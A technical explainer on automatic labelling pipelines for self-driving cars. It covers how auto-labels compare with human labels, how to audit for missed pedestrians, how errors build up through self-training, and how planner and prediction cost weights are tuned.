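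Half of the objects that CTRL still missed had fewer than five lidar points, and most tracks with many misses lasted less than 2.5 seconds. A pedestrian who appears briefly between parked cars can fit both descriptions. The test was also lenient, because it counted an object as found if any of up to 200 predicted boxes per frame overlapped it at all, even a low-confidence one. A company that discards low-confidence boxes would therefore miss more people than this test counted as missed.

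### Comparisons with human labellers

Qi and colleagues compared 3DAL with human labellers on five randomly chosen 20-second recordings from the dataset's validation set. They asked three experienced labellers to relabel each recording independently, then scored the labellers and 3DAL against the dataset's official vehicle boxes.

A box counts as correct if it overlaps the official box enough. Overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover, the same ratio as in SMIRK's test but with volumes instead of areas. The usual threshold for vehicles is 0.7. For a car 4.5 metres long, 1.9 metres wide and 1.6 metres high, a correctly sized and angled box still passes if it is off by up to 79 centimetres lengthwise, 34 centimetres sideways or 28 centimetres vertically, as long as it is off in only one of these directions. At a threshold of 0.8, these limits shrink to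 50, 21 and 18 centimetres.

The score is average precision (AP). The evaluation program sorts the boxes from most to least confident and goes down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. In its simplest form, with $N$ real objects, $K$ correct boxes and $P_k$ the precision when the program reaches the $k$-th correct box,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k$$

Objects without a correct box lower the score because they add nothing to the sum, and wrong boxes lower it by reducing precision. The table gives the results on the five recordings as percentages. "From above" means the program ignored height.

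| Labeller | 3D, 0.7 | 3D, 0.8 | From above, 0.7 | From above, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three people | 86.45 | 60.49 | 93.86 | 86.27 |
| 3DAL (2021) | 85.37 | 56.93 | 92.80 | 87.55 |
| CTRL (2023) | 90.19 | 66.28 | 94.26 | 89.66 |
| DetZero (2023) | 90.24 | 67.61 | 95.15 | 90.04 |

In 2021, 3DAL's auto-labels scored about a point below the average human labeller at the usual threshold. The gap was wider at a threshold of 0.8, mostly because 3DAL got heights wrong. In 2023, CTRL and DetZero both beat the human average on every measure.

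This is weaker evidence of better-than-human labelling than it looks. The test covers only vehicles, in 100 seconds of driving. People also drew the official boxes, so the score measures agreement with one team of labellers. CTRL and DetZero trained on that dataset's boxes, so they could learn the team's habits, such as where to put the bottom of a box.

The scoring may also have put people at a disadvantage. People don't give each box a confidence score as a detector does, so Qi and colleagues ranked the human boxes by how many lidar points each contained. The ranking can change the AP even when the boxes stay the same. Suppose there are ten cars and a labeller draws nine correct boxes and one wrong one. The AP is 0.90 if the wrong box is ranked last and 0.71 if it is ranked first.

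It is also unclear whether the labellers worked from single frames. Ma and colleagues say the relabelling used single frames, whereas the official labels used several. Qi and colleagues say only that the labellers followed the dataset's own protocol. If the labellers worked from single frames, they had much less information than the software.

### What average precision leaves out

Average precision pools all the objects of a type, so a labeller can do badly on a small but important group and still score well. Suppose a set of recordings contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them far away. One auto-labeller finds 95% of the pedestrians at every distance, 950 in total. Another finds 931 of the 950 nearby pedestrians but only 20 of the 50 distant ones. The second labeller finds 951 pedestrians, one more than the first, even though it misses 60% of those far away.

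Ma and colleagues found that DetZero labelled fewer pedestrians than human labellers did, and that the ones it missed included hard cases at long range. Yet a detector they trained mostly on DetZero's labels scored higher on pedestrians than one trained only on human labels, 78.9 against 77.5. They attribute this to fewer false detections. The score doesn't distinguish between the consequences of false detections and missed pedestrians, though for a planner the first may mean needless braking and the second may mean a collision.

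The comparison with people also left out the hardest objects. It used the dataset's easier level, which covers only objects with more than five lidar points. At least half of the objects that CTRL missed completely had too few points to be included.

A company can avoid much of this by reporting complete misses separately, as Fan and colleagues did, and by breaking them down by object type, distance, lighting and how much of the object was visible.

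### Errors in human labels

Human labels contain many errors too. A leading labelling company produced the boxes for a public dataset from Lyft's self-driving group. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, manually searched the dataset's 46 validation scenes. They found errors in 32 of them, including unlabelled moving cars within 20 metres of the recording vehicle.

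They also checked one 15-second scene from their own data exhaustively and found 24 objects that the labellers had missed completely. In another case, a motorcycle close to the car was visible for less than a second because other vehicles hid it the rest of the time. Both the labellers and the expert auditors who checked their work missed it.

Fan and colleagues asked experienced labellers to relabel 1,000 vehicles on which CTRL and the official labels disagreed. CTRL's boxes overlapped each set of human boxes, official and new, more than the two human sets overlapped each other. This supports using an auto-labeller to find faults in human labels. Because the sample contained only disagreements, it can't show how often CTRL and the official labels were wrong in the same way.

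### Labels that explain a decision

Labels for reasoning are newer, and mach(ine-written first drafts of them have been noticeably less reliable. Huang and colleagues, at UCLA and the self-driving company Motional, built a dataset of 20,000 clips of difficult driving. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score more than 100,000 candidate clips for difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts checked those that scored 5 or more.

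Gemini then generated decision labels, which describe what the vehicle did and why, and counterfactual labels, which classify a different action as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. One expert reviewed each of these labels and a second audited the result. The experts corrected errors and removed cases they could not settle.

| Machine label | Share that experts accepted before correction |
|---|---|
| The clip shows a valid difficult scenario | 81.72% |
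| Decision and its explanation | 84.69% |
| Judgement of an alternative action | 76.11% |

These rates describe the drafts, not the finished dataset. They give an idea of what would have entered the training data without label review, including nearly one in four judgements of alternative actions that the experts did not accept. The scenario rate covers only the clips that Gemini rated as difficult, so it does not show how many difficult clips Gemini missed.

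The labelling instructions add a further risk because they require the model to treat the vehicle's recorded path as the truth. If the images, traffic signals or map seem to conflict with that path, the model must interpret the scene in a way that fits the path. For example, if the driver ran a red light, the model might describe the light as green, when the right label would be that the driver made a mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the future can bias the explanations. They treat the labels as explanations of what the driver did rather than proof that it was the best choice, and they rely on the reviewers to remove unsupported claims.

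*DriveFoundry* (2026), a November paper from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, handles hindsight more carefully by recording what was known at the moment of the decision separately from what happened later. Rules first derive the car's actions from its path and suggest reasons based on lanes, traffic signals and the gap to other vehicles. A VLM refines these suggestions, and people correct the result. Judgements that are too uncertain are marked as unusable for training.

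Xiaomi keeps human review but varies the amount by label type. People inspect samples of the basic object and road labels, verify the VLM's labels for relations between objects, and review the reasons for decisions. As the labelling model improves, the company plans to shift the review of reasons towards sampling and difficult cases. When a model labels new batches, reviewers concentrate on low-confidence labels, rare scenes and cases where models disagree.

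Checking only low-confidence labels is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it misses errors in high-confidence labels. Kang and colleagues found detector errors with confidence scores as high as 95%. Reviewers therefore also have to check some high-confidence labels.

### When reviewers see the machine's answer first

A reviewer checking a suggested label may accept a plausible box or explanation even if they would have produced a different one on their own. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it raises the agreement rate without improving the labels.

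Anchoring may have raised the agreement rates for Gemini's labels, because the experts saw the drafts first. Huang and colleagues have no explanations that people wrote independently, so they cannot separate real agreement from anchoring. A second reviewer helps less than it might seem, because that person sees a machine-made label that a colleague has already approved.

A company can measure how often machine suggestions lead reviewers to miss errors by planting mistakes. Suppose it takes 200 labels that experts have checked, changes each one into an error the auto-labeller has made before, and mixes them into the normal review queue. If reviewers let 30 through, they catch 85%. The company also has other people label the same 200 scenes from scratch. If these people make the same mistake in only 10 scenes, the suggestions probably account for about 20 of the 30 failures. The planted errors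 should include deleted boxes, because reviewers who are good at correcting bad boxes may still fail to notice missing ones.

Suggested labels can still save a lot of work if people choose the right ones to correct. Fan and colleagues gave their software one official box for each vehicle, and it used the vehicle's shape to align the boxes in the other frames. The strict 3D score rose from 64.9 to 76.5. Carefully placing one box may improve the labels more than clicking through 200 nearly correct ones.

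### A checking procedure

The checks that take the least computation are consistency rules, which can run on every label. Some rules compare labels over time. A car should not vanish and reappear from frame to frame, change size or travel at 300 miles an hour. Other rules compare sensors. Software can project each lidar box into the camera image and check whether a camera detector found something in the same place. A pedestrian detected in the image with no matching lidar box suggests a missing label. These rules can't catch mistakes that are consistent, such as a statue labelled as a pedestrian in every frame and from every sensor.

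A second auto-labeller, trained on different labels and, if possible, using different sensors, can catch some of what the rules miss. People then review the cases where the two labellers disagree. Agreement is less informative, particularly for distant and half-hidden objects, because these are hard for any system and both labellers may get them wrong.

Both checks can produce more suspected errors than anyone has time to review, so the next job is to rank them. Fixy, the system that Kang and colleagues built, looks for missing labels as follows:

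1. A detector runs on the recording, and Fixy matches its boxes with the existing labels and links them over time.
2. Fixy sets aside every track that has a label. The remaining tracks are either objects that the labellers missed or false detections.
3. From existing labels, Fixy has learned which sizes and speeds are common for each type of object. It uses these to give each remaining track a score, the average logarithm of how likely its features are.
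4. Reviewers start with the highest scores, because a track that behaves like a real object probably is one.

In the researchers' example, a detector finds an unlabelled truck in two frames. The likelihoods are 0.37 and 0.39 for its volumes and 0.21 for its speed, so its score is

$$\frac{\ln 0.37 + \ln 0.39 + \ln 0.21}{3} \approx -1.17$$

The number matters only for comparison with other tracks.

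On the Lyft scenes, 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 39% for the best version of an earlier method with hand-written rules. In the scene with 24 missing objects, Fixy's top ten suggestions for each object type together included 18 of them. Fixy also found the missed motorcycle.

To check auto-labels this way, a company would use them in place of the human labels and compare them with the output of a different detector. Fixy cannot find an object that both systems missed. In the missing-label search, it also ignores tracks with only one or two detections and gives low scores to objects of unusual size or speed, so a reviewer may never see a person who appears very briefly or moves oddly.

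Random human audits can show how common labelling errors are, which Fixy's ranked list can't do because its items aren't chosen at random. But random audits are an inefficient way to find individual errors. If an auto-labeller misses 0.5% of pedestrians, a random check of ten pedestrians will find a miss only about once in 20 tries, whereas Fixy's top ten contained about seven errors.

### How large an audit has to be

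Suppose auditors check $n$ pedestrians and find that the auto-labeller missed none. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auto-labeller misses none of 3,000 pedestrians, its miss rate is below about 0.1%. One miss raises that limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. An auto-labeller with CTRL's miss rate of 0.53% would miss about 16.

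The calculation holds only if the auditors find the pedestrians in the raw recordings. A sample of 3,000 boxes from the label file can reveal false or misplaced boxes but not missing ones, since every pedestrian in it already has a box. To measure misses, the company should pick random moments from its logs and have the auditors mark every pedestrian without seeing the auto-labels. They should be able to play the video forwards and backwards, because someone hidden in one frame may be obvious a second later. Software then compares their marks with the auto-labels.

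The formula also assumes that each pedestrian is a separate test. The Waymo validation recordings contain about 11 labelled pedestrians a frame, so auditors could reach 3,000 in fewer than 300 frames. But people in the same frame share the same light, weather and street, and the auto-labeller may miss several for the same reason. If $m$ is the number of pedestrians per frame and $\rho$ the correlation between their results, the sample is worth only

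$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pedestrians. With 11 per frame and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 pedestrians count as 1,500, and the limit doubles to 0.2%. Repeated frames of the same person add even less, so auditors should count each person once and spread the sample over many drives.

Auditors also miss people, as the motorcycle case suggests. If planted errors show that they catch only 80% of missing labels, the company has to divide its limit by 0.8, which raises it from 0.1% to 0.125%.

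A low overall miss rate may still hide a high one in a particular group. If only 50 of the 3,000 pedestrians were far away at night, finding no misses among them shows only that the group's miss rate is below about 6%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the auditors would need 3,000 pedestrians from that group. A company therefore has to decide in advance which groups matter most and sample more heavily from them. It also has to repeat the audit when it changes the auto-labeller or starts driving in a new area, because the old sample no longer represents the new labels.

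## Retraining on data the fleet has labelled itself

Once a batch of auto-labels has passed its checks, the pipeline can train a new model on it. That model may then help select or label the next batch of logs. A labelling error can therefore affect several generations of models, and it gets harder to spot because later labels agree with it.

### Triggers and log selection

A company can retrain on a schedule or in response to a specific need. Baidu retrained when it moved to a new area, while Waymo and Pony.ai look for situations that their software handles badly. A change elsewhere in the software can also force retraining, such as a new perception model that alters the inputs to prediction. Retraining more often is not always better, because each run takes computing time and can cause a regression, in which the new version fails a case that the deployed version handles correctly.

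A fleet records far more than a company can train on, so software has to choose which recordings to use. One method is to sort them by content. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a survey of driving data platforms, describes software that assigns video frames to predefined categories, such as highway, snow or fog. An engineer who needs more footage of snow can then search for it, but only if snow is one of the categories.

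Another method is to let the driving system flag its own problems, for example by saving a recording whenever the detector's confidence is low. This leaves out mistakes the system cannot recognise. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 pedestrians in dark clothing at night. The detector finds 800 with high confidence and 150 with low confidence, and misses the other 50. The system saves recordings of only the 150 low-confidence cases. The next model does better on such cases and raises fewer flags, which looks like progress, but it may still miss pedestrians like the other 50.

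To collect those cases, the company needs triggers that don't depend on the detector's confidence, such as a test driver's takeover or a radar return with no matching object. Software can also look for objects that the detector first reported at ten metres on an open road, where it should have found them much earlier. The company can also run its auto-labeller on a random sample of logs and compare the boxes with what the car detected at the time. Random sampling doesn't require anyone to guess what a failure will look like.

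### Logging inputs on the car

Apollo's prediction models take the perception system's output as input. A company can recompute that output in the data centre from raw sensor data or, as Xu and colleagues did, save what the car's own software produced.

This way, the model trains on the kind of input it will get on the road. Offboard software has more time and can use later frames, so it might produce smooth estimates of a cyclist's speed while the car's own estimates jump about. A model trained on the smooth speeds could mistake each jump for real braking or acceleration. But logging doesn't remove every mismatch. Apollo's software, for example, draws the picture of the surroundings both on the car and in the data centre, so the two programs have to give the same result.

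The drawback is that saved inputs become outdated when the perception software changes. Apollo's published model was trained on driving data processed by version 5.0 of the company's detection and positioning software. If a later version places bounding boxes differently or tracks cyclists for longer, the old records no longer match what the cars produce. The symptom would be a drop in prediction accuracy just after a perception update, with no change to the prediction model. The company can then run the new perception software on the raw recordings, if it kept them, or discard the old records. Either way, it needs to know which software version produced each record.

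The inputs should contain the car's usual errors, because the model has to cope with them, but the labels should be as accurate as possible. It therefore makes sense to pair inputs logged on the car with labels from an offboard auto-labeller. Apollo instead used the car's perception for both.

### Student models trained on auto-labels

Engineers often call the auto-labeller the teacher and the model trained on its labels the student. Qi et al. and Ma et al. both tested how accurate a student can get. Each team trained its auto-labeller on human labels for 79 recordings, a tenth of the Waymo Open Dataset's training set, and used it to label the other 719. They then used different mixes of labels to train students that process only one frame at a time. The table gives the students' average precision, measured against human labels. The two teams used different students, so only scores in the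 same column are comparable.

| Student's training labels | Qi, vehicles | Ma, vehicles | Ma, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for all recordings | 71.2 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| Human labels for 10% | 64.3 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Auto-labels for the other 90% | not tested | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| Human labels for 10%, auto-labels for 90% | 70.0 | 74.4 | 78.9 |

When the teams took away 90% of the human labels, the student models performed worse on both vehicles and pedestrians. Auto-labels made up more than four fifths of that loss for vehicles and more than the whole loss for pedestrians. Giving Ma and colleagues' student the human labels as well added only about 0.3 points, probably because the auto-labeller had already learned from them.

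The students also learned from the gaps in the labels. Ma and colleagues found that 83% of human-labelled vehicles with at least five lidar points had a correct auto-label, compared with 34% of those with fewer points. For pedestrians the figures were 84% and 53%. Some of the remaining objects may have had a badly placed box, and others had none. Training normally penalises a detector for drawing a box where the labels have none, so a student can learn to treat objects with few lidar points as background. Ma and colleagues suggest that their student did well partly because it could concentrate on easier examples.

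Camera detectors can learn from auto-labels too. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) used large pretrained models to label images in four datasets and trained small, fast detectors on the results. These detectors could compete with ones trained on human labels, but a badly configured auto-labeller made them worse. For example, a confidence threshold that is too low lets false boxes into the training data, and one that is too high removes faint objects.

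### SteerVLA: driving instructions without human labellers

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied automatic labelling to driving decisions. In its system, a vision-language model uses the front camera image, the route and the car's recent motion to write an instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly left around roadworks. A second model turns the instruction into a path and a speed.

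Software wrote the training labels for both parts, and no person checked them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first received an image with the car's future path drawn on it and named the basic action, such as "continuing straight". It then received the car's speed and heading over time and added detail, such as normal acceleration with a slight drift to the right. The software also described the surrounding traffic.

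Gao and colleagues tested the system on 220 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions. SimLingo, the best earlier system in their comparison, scored 85.94. The two-part design scored 88.81 with SimLingo's original labels and 90.71 with the new ones. The new labels therefore account for 1.9 of the 4.8 points gained over SimLingo, and the design accounts for the rest.

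Here the automatic labelling built on existing annotations, refining action labels in SimLingo's dataset and taking the positions of other vehicles from 3D boxes. For a test on real recordings, the pipeline had to generate its labels from raw driving data. The system did about as well as existing methods, but this test measured only how closely it matched the recorded path. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the vision-language model limits the quality of their labels, especially for events that unfold over time.

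The result is most relevant to labels that describe what a car did. Software can check a label such as "accelerates" against the recorded speed, although Gao and colleagues did not describe such a check. A label saying that another manoeuvre would have been safe has no recording to be checked against, and Huang and colleagues' experts rejected this type of label most often. SteerVLA gives little reason to stop reviewing labels of this second type.

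### How errors build up over several rounds

In self-training, a model labels training data for its successor. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to a network's own incorrect labels. The usual defence is to keep only labels the model is confident in, but *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) points out that a model's errors still feed back into training. According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the bias is worse with fewer human labels, and most of the harm may occur early in training, when more of the model's labels are wrong.

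A detector can also miss objects, and these misses could build up over rounds of retraining. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector finds 80% of people in wheelchairs and labels the next batch of logs. Its successor, trained on those labels, detects 95% of the people labelled, or 76% of the total. If each round repeats this loss, the rate drops to about 62% after five rounds and keeps falling.

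Now suppose people label a tenth of each batch and miss nobody. This puts back a tenth of the wheelchair users that the detector would have missed. If $r_k$ is the detection rate in round $k$ and $s$ is the share of misses that the labels put back, then

$$r_{k+1} = 0.95\,\bigl[r_k + s\,(1-r_k)\bigr], \qquad r_\infty = \frac{0.95\,s}{1-0.95\,(1-s)}$$

With $s = 0.1$, the rate is about 72% after five rounds and eventually settles near 66%. To hold it at 80%, people would have to label about 21% of each batch.

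The auto-labeller can also correct misses without human labels, by using later parts of the recording. If half of the missed people later come close enough for it to recover them, $s$ is 0.5. The rate then rises from 80% to 85.5% in one round and settles near 90%. Whether retraining makes the detector better or worse therefore depends on how many of its misses the labels correct.

Qi and colleagues measured this difference over a single round. Their student, trained on human labels from the main dataset, scored 59.4 on vehicles in a new domain. They then added 680 recordings from outside the main dataset. The score rose to 60.3 when the student labelled these recordings itself, and to 64.2 when 3DAL labelled them. Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 3DAL also uses a larger detector.

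The teacher in that experiment had learned only from human labels, so the student's mistakes could not affect it. A company can do the same by never training its auto-labeller on its own output or the student's. The auto-labeller then won't drift, but it will improve only when engineers redesign it or people add labels.

### What happened in repeated self-training

The fixed 5% loss in the illustration is pessimistic in one respect, because a detector can find more objects than its labels contain. *Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (2022) presents MODEST, which starts without human labels and compares several drives along the same road. Lidar points that appear on some drives but not others probably belong to traffic rather than to buildings or other fixed objects. MODEST draws boxes around these temporary points, trains a detector on those boxes, and has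 the detector relabel the recordings for the next round. Before each new round, it removes boxes whose points look permanent.

The first detector already found more objects than its labels contained, because many of the labelling errors were inconsistent. A car parked in the same place on every drive got no box, but similar cars elsewhere were labelled, so the network still learned what cars look like. Errors that follow a consistent pattern don't cancel out in this way.

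The researchers also tested a version without the comparison between drives. The table gives the overall average precision in bird's-eye view and the highest share of each object type that the detector could find, both as percentages.

| Detector | Overall score | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the comparison, first detector | 42.5 | 54.6 | 10.2 | 50.5 |
| The same, after 10 more rounds | 57.3 | 72.6 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
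| The same, after 40 more rounds | 64.4 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 62.9 |
| Without the comparison, first detector | 21.8 | 43.7 | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| The same, after 10 more rounds | 30.9 | 52.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 |
| Trained on human labels | 69.5 | 83.6 | 53.8 | 67.5 |

Without the comparison, the overall score improved by nearly half while the detector almost stopped finding pedestrians. An engineer who looked only at this average would have approved all ten rounds. This version also started from worse labels, so the missing filter may not explain the whole decline in pedestrian detection. In a separate test that changed only the filter, the overall score after ten rounds was 57.3 with the filter and 48.9 without it.

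False detections can persist as well. Dao, Caesar and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient 3D Object Detection For Road-Side Units*, trained vehicle detectors for lidar sensors mounted at junctions. Their detector mistook a bus stop for a truck and a wall for a car, and some such errors passed the confidence filter and became labels for the next round. At a real junction in Germany, one round raised the detection score from 4.3 to 21.9, but the average error in a vehicle's heading rose from 1 degree to 60 and stayed there. A planner that relied on those headings could predict the wrong direction of travel for a car.

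Dao and colleagues corrected the detector with 100 human-labelled lidar scans, 5% of the German training set, and found that these labels helped more when used repeatedly. Using them once, after self-training, gave a score of 54.6. Alternating twice between self-training and the human labels gave 67.1, close to the 69.6 of a detector trained entirely on human labels.

### Gates that stop a bad batch

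Before a batch reaches training, software can compare its numbers of cars, pedestrians and cyclists with those in earlier batches from similar roads. A slow decline is easier to miss than a collapse like the one in the pedestrian column above. If each round loses 5% of cyclists and the alarm goes off at a 10% loss, comparing each batch with the previous one will never trigger it. Comparing with a fixed early batch will trigger it in the third round, when the total loss reaches 14%. Counts don't work well for rare objects, because if a batch normally contains 20 wheelchair users, chance alone will often change that number by four or five.

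For rare objects, the company needs anchor data, a fixed set of recordings that people have labelled from scratch. Each new version of the auto-labeller has to label these recordings first, and the gate blocks any version that misses more objects of any important type than the approved version did. A second set of human labels, which must not overlap with the first, can go into training. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* reports that including a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every small training batch reduces confirmation bias.

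A third gate limits the share of auto-labels in the training data. The evidence doesn't support a universal limit. Dao and colleagues needed human labels for only 5% of the German data, while the wheelchair illustration needed 21% just to avoid a decline. The limit should apply to each type of object, because a batch with 10% human labels overall may have none for wheelchair users. Limiting how many rounds can pass without new human labels also makes sense.

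The confidence threshold needs its own gate. *LISO* (2024), another study of self-training with lidar, found that a small, precise set of starting labels worked better than a larger set with more errors. But a strict threshold also removes the labels for faint and unusual objects, which training then treats as background. Engineers can avoid this by marking doubtful areas as "ignore", so that detections there do not affect training.

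When a gate blocks a batch, someone has to find out whether the labels or the traffic changed. A week of rain can reduce the number of labelled cyclists as much as a faulty auto-labeller can. People can usually tell which it was by checking a small random sample of the batch.

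## Letting software choose the settings

Retraining on a new batch of labels also means choosing settings that training does not learn. A tuning program can try thousands of them without human supervision and keep whichever scores best. But a setting can score best because it raises the score without improving the driving, or because of chance in the test.

### What a tuning program can change

Much of the tuning adjusts how a network trains, such as its learning rate or how many examples it processes before each update. A program can also search over the network's structure, such as the number and type of its layers. Larger networks are often more accurate but slower, and a moving car needs results within milliseconds.

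Planners and some prediction programs also have cost weights, which set how much a hard turn counts against a possible path compared with, say, passing close to another car. A badly chosen learning rate usually produces a model that scores poorly in tests, but a bad cost weight can change how much room the car leaves a cyclist without changing any network or its test results.

### Random and Bayesian search

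In random search, the program draws many settings at random, trains a model with each and keeps the best. The runs can go in parallel, but many of them waste computing time on poor settings.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to try next. *PRISM* (2026) tunes the cost weights of a planner for two robot arms in this way:

1. The program fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any set of weights $w$, this model estimates the cost $C(w)$ of performing the task with them and how uncertain that estimate is.
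2. It picks the weights with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which they would beat the best cost so far: $\text{EI}(w) = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, C_{\text{best}} - C(w))]$.
3. It runs the whole task with these weights, adds up the cost and returns to the first step.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the weights with the lowest observed cost.

The last step is risky if the measurements are noisy. *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) describes 32 runs around a test course, all affected by sensor drift and changing conditions. Run 31 scored best, and scores had been improving steadily since about run 25, so the tuning had clearly helped. But the best of several similar runs probably also benefited from favourable conditions.

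### Apollo's cost-weight tuner

Cost weights can also come from recorded driving. Apollo's tuner works this way for lower-priority vehicles, for which one model predicts an intention and a separate program draws the path. In the example that Xu and colleagues give, the intention model estimates a 40% chance that a vehicle goes straight on, 40% that it turns left and 20% that it turns right. The path program finds lanes that fit each intention, combines them with speeds the vehicle could physically manage, and gives each resulting path a cost:

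$$C = \theta_1 C_{\text{acc}} + \theta_2 C_{\text{cent}} + \theta_3 C_{\text{col}}$$

$$C_{\text{acc}} = \sum_i a_i^2, \qquad C_{\text{cent}} = \frac{1}{Z_1}\sum_i (v_i^2\kappa_i)^2, \qquad C_{\text{col}} = \frac{1}{Z_2}\sum_i e^{-d_i^2}$$

The first term penalises speeding up and braking, where $a_i$ is the acceleration at point $i$ on the path. The second penalises fast cornering, because speed squared times curvature, $v_i^2\kappa_i$, is the sideways (centripetal) acceleration. The third penalises coming close to the Apollo car, where $d_i$ is the distance between the other vehicle's predicted position and the Apollo car's planned path. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are scaling constants, and the three values of $\theta$ are the weights to tune.

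The program then combines the cost with the intention model's estimate, called the prior:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot \text{prior}\cdot e^{-C}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7.

Suppose a van in the next lane may yield to the Apollo car or cut in front of it. The two paths have equal priors and equal cornering costs, and the acceleration weight is 1.

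| Path | Acceleration cost | Collision cost | Total with collision weight 1 | Total with collision weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Cuts in | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

With a collision weight of 1, the chance of a cut-in is $e^{-1.5}/(e^{-1.5}+e^{-2.1})$, or about 65%. With a weight of 3, it is $e^{-3.5}/(e^{-3.5}+e^{-2.3})$, or about 23%.

A higher collision weight may make the Apollo car less careful. It makes the software predict that the van will drive more carefully, so the planner may leave less room for a cut-in. A change to the prediction weights can therefore alter how the car drives even if nobody touches the planner.

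### How the tuner learns the weights

To find the weights, the tuner compares each recorded path with sampled alternatives from the same moment. It looks for weights that make the recorded path cheaper than every alternative by at least a small margin $\delta$. If $\hat{\xi}_n$ is the recorded path in example $n$ and $\xi_{n,m}$ is the $m$-th alternative, the tuner minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \sum_m \max\bigl(0,\; C(\theta;\hat{\xi}_n) - C(\theta;\xi_{n,m}) + \delta\bigr)$$

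Xu and colleagues use a Siamese network for this, which means that both paths go through the same cost function with the same weights.

Suppose the van in the example actually yielded, and $\delta$ is 0.1. With a collision weight of 1, the loss is 2.1 − 1.5 + 0.1, or 0.7, so the tuner raises the weight. The loss reaches zero at a weight of about 1.78, where the cost of yielding is exactly 0.1 lower than the cost of cutting in. Alternatives that cost at least $\delta$ more than the recorded path add nothing to the loss, so the tuning depends only on alternatives with similar or lower costs.

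Without the margin, the tuner could set every weight to zero. All paths would then get the same score and the loss would be zero, but the weights would be useless.

The margin also affects the predicted probabilities, because doubling $\delta$ doubles the weights that minimise this loss. In the example, doubling all the weights from their values in the last column would lower the predicted chance of a cut-in from 23% to 8%, without any new evidence about vans. With unequal priors, it could even change which path is rated most likely. Xu and colleagues say only that $\delta$ is a small positive constant, so even this automatic tuner has a setting that somebody has to choose. A company that uses the probabilities should check them against held-out logs, where about 23% of the vans given a 23% chance of cutting in should have done so.

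### Who removes the unsafe paths

Xu and colleagues write that this kind of tuning assumes human paths, "excluding the unsafe ones", are statistically optimal. They describe the pipeline as free of human intervention, so software presumably excludes the unsafe paths, but they don't say so or give a rule for it, such as a minimum gap between vehicles. Any such rule in effect labels every path as safe or unsafe, and an error in it would shift the weights without leaving an incorrect bounding box for an auditor to find.

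Apollo's earlier tuner, which set the weights of the car's own planner, doesn't answer the question either. In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018) assume that, on average, a human driver's path ranks near the top of the possible paths in a given situation. They used more than 1,000 hours of expert driving and filtered out frames with no obstacles or changes of speed. This filter removes uneventful driving but would keep a late brake or a close pass, because both involve an obstacle and usually a change of speed.

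Leaving unsafe paths out of the training data makes sense for a planner, since the car should not copy them, but it can do harm in prediction, because real drivers do cut in dangerously. Suppose that in 100 similar situations 77 vans yielded and 23 cut in, and a filter discards the ten closest cut-ins as unsafe. Only 13 of the remaining 90 vans, or 14%, cut in. A model that matches these records will predict fewer cut-ins than the car will meet. It would be better to remove only tracking errors from the prediction data, and to have a person check a sample of what the filter discards.

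With the 2018 tuner's weights, the planner had no collisions in more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, and by late July 2018 it had driven over 25,000 miles on the road. It also kept acceleration and braking within limits 99.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a rival method that pooled all situations instead of comparing paths within each one. But the rival method had no collisions either, and Fan and colleagues don't compare their weights with hand-tuned ones. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes that comparison and finds that learned weights produce clearly more human-like plans, as expected for weights fitted to human driving.

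### Waymo's published searches

Population-based training starts with many networks that have different random settings. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes how Waymo used it with the AI laboratory DeepMind. Every 15 minutes, software scored the networks and replaced weak ones with copies of stronger ones. Each copy kept what its parent had learned and went on training with slightly altered settings. The settings can therefore change during training instead of staying fixed.

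Waymo let software choose the settings for a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It aimed to keep recall, the share of real road users the network finds, above 99% while reducing false detections. The resulting network had 24% fewer false detections than the hand-tuned one and needed half the training time and computing resources. Chen writes that recall stayed high but doesn't give the figure. If recall had fallen from 99.6% to 99.1%, the network would still have met the target but missed more than twice as many people.

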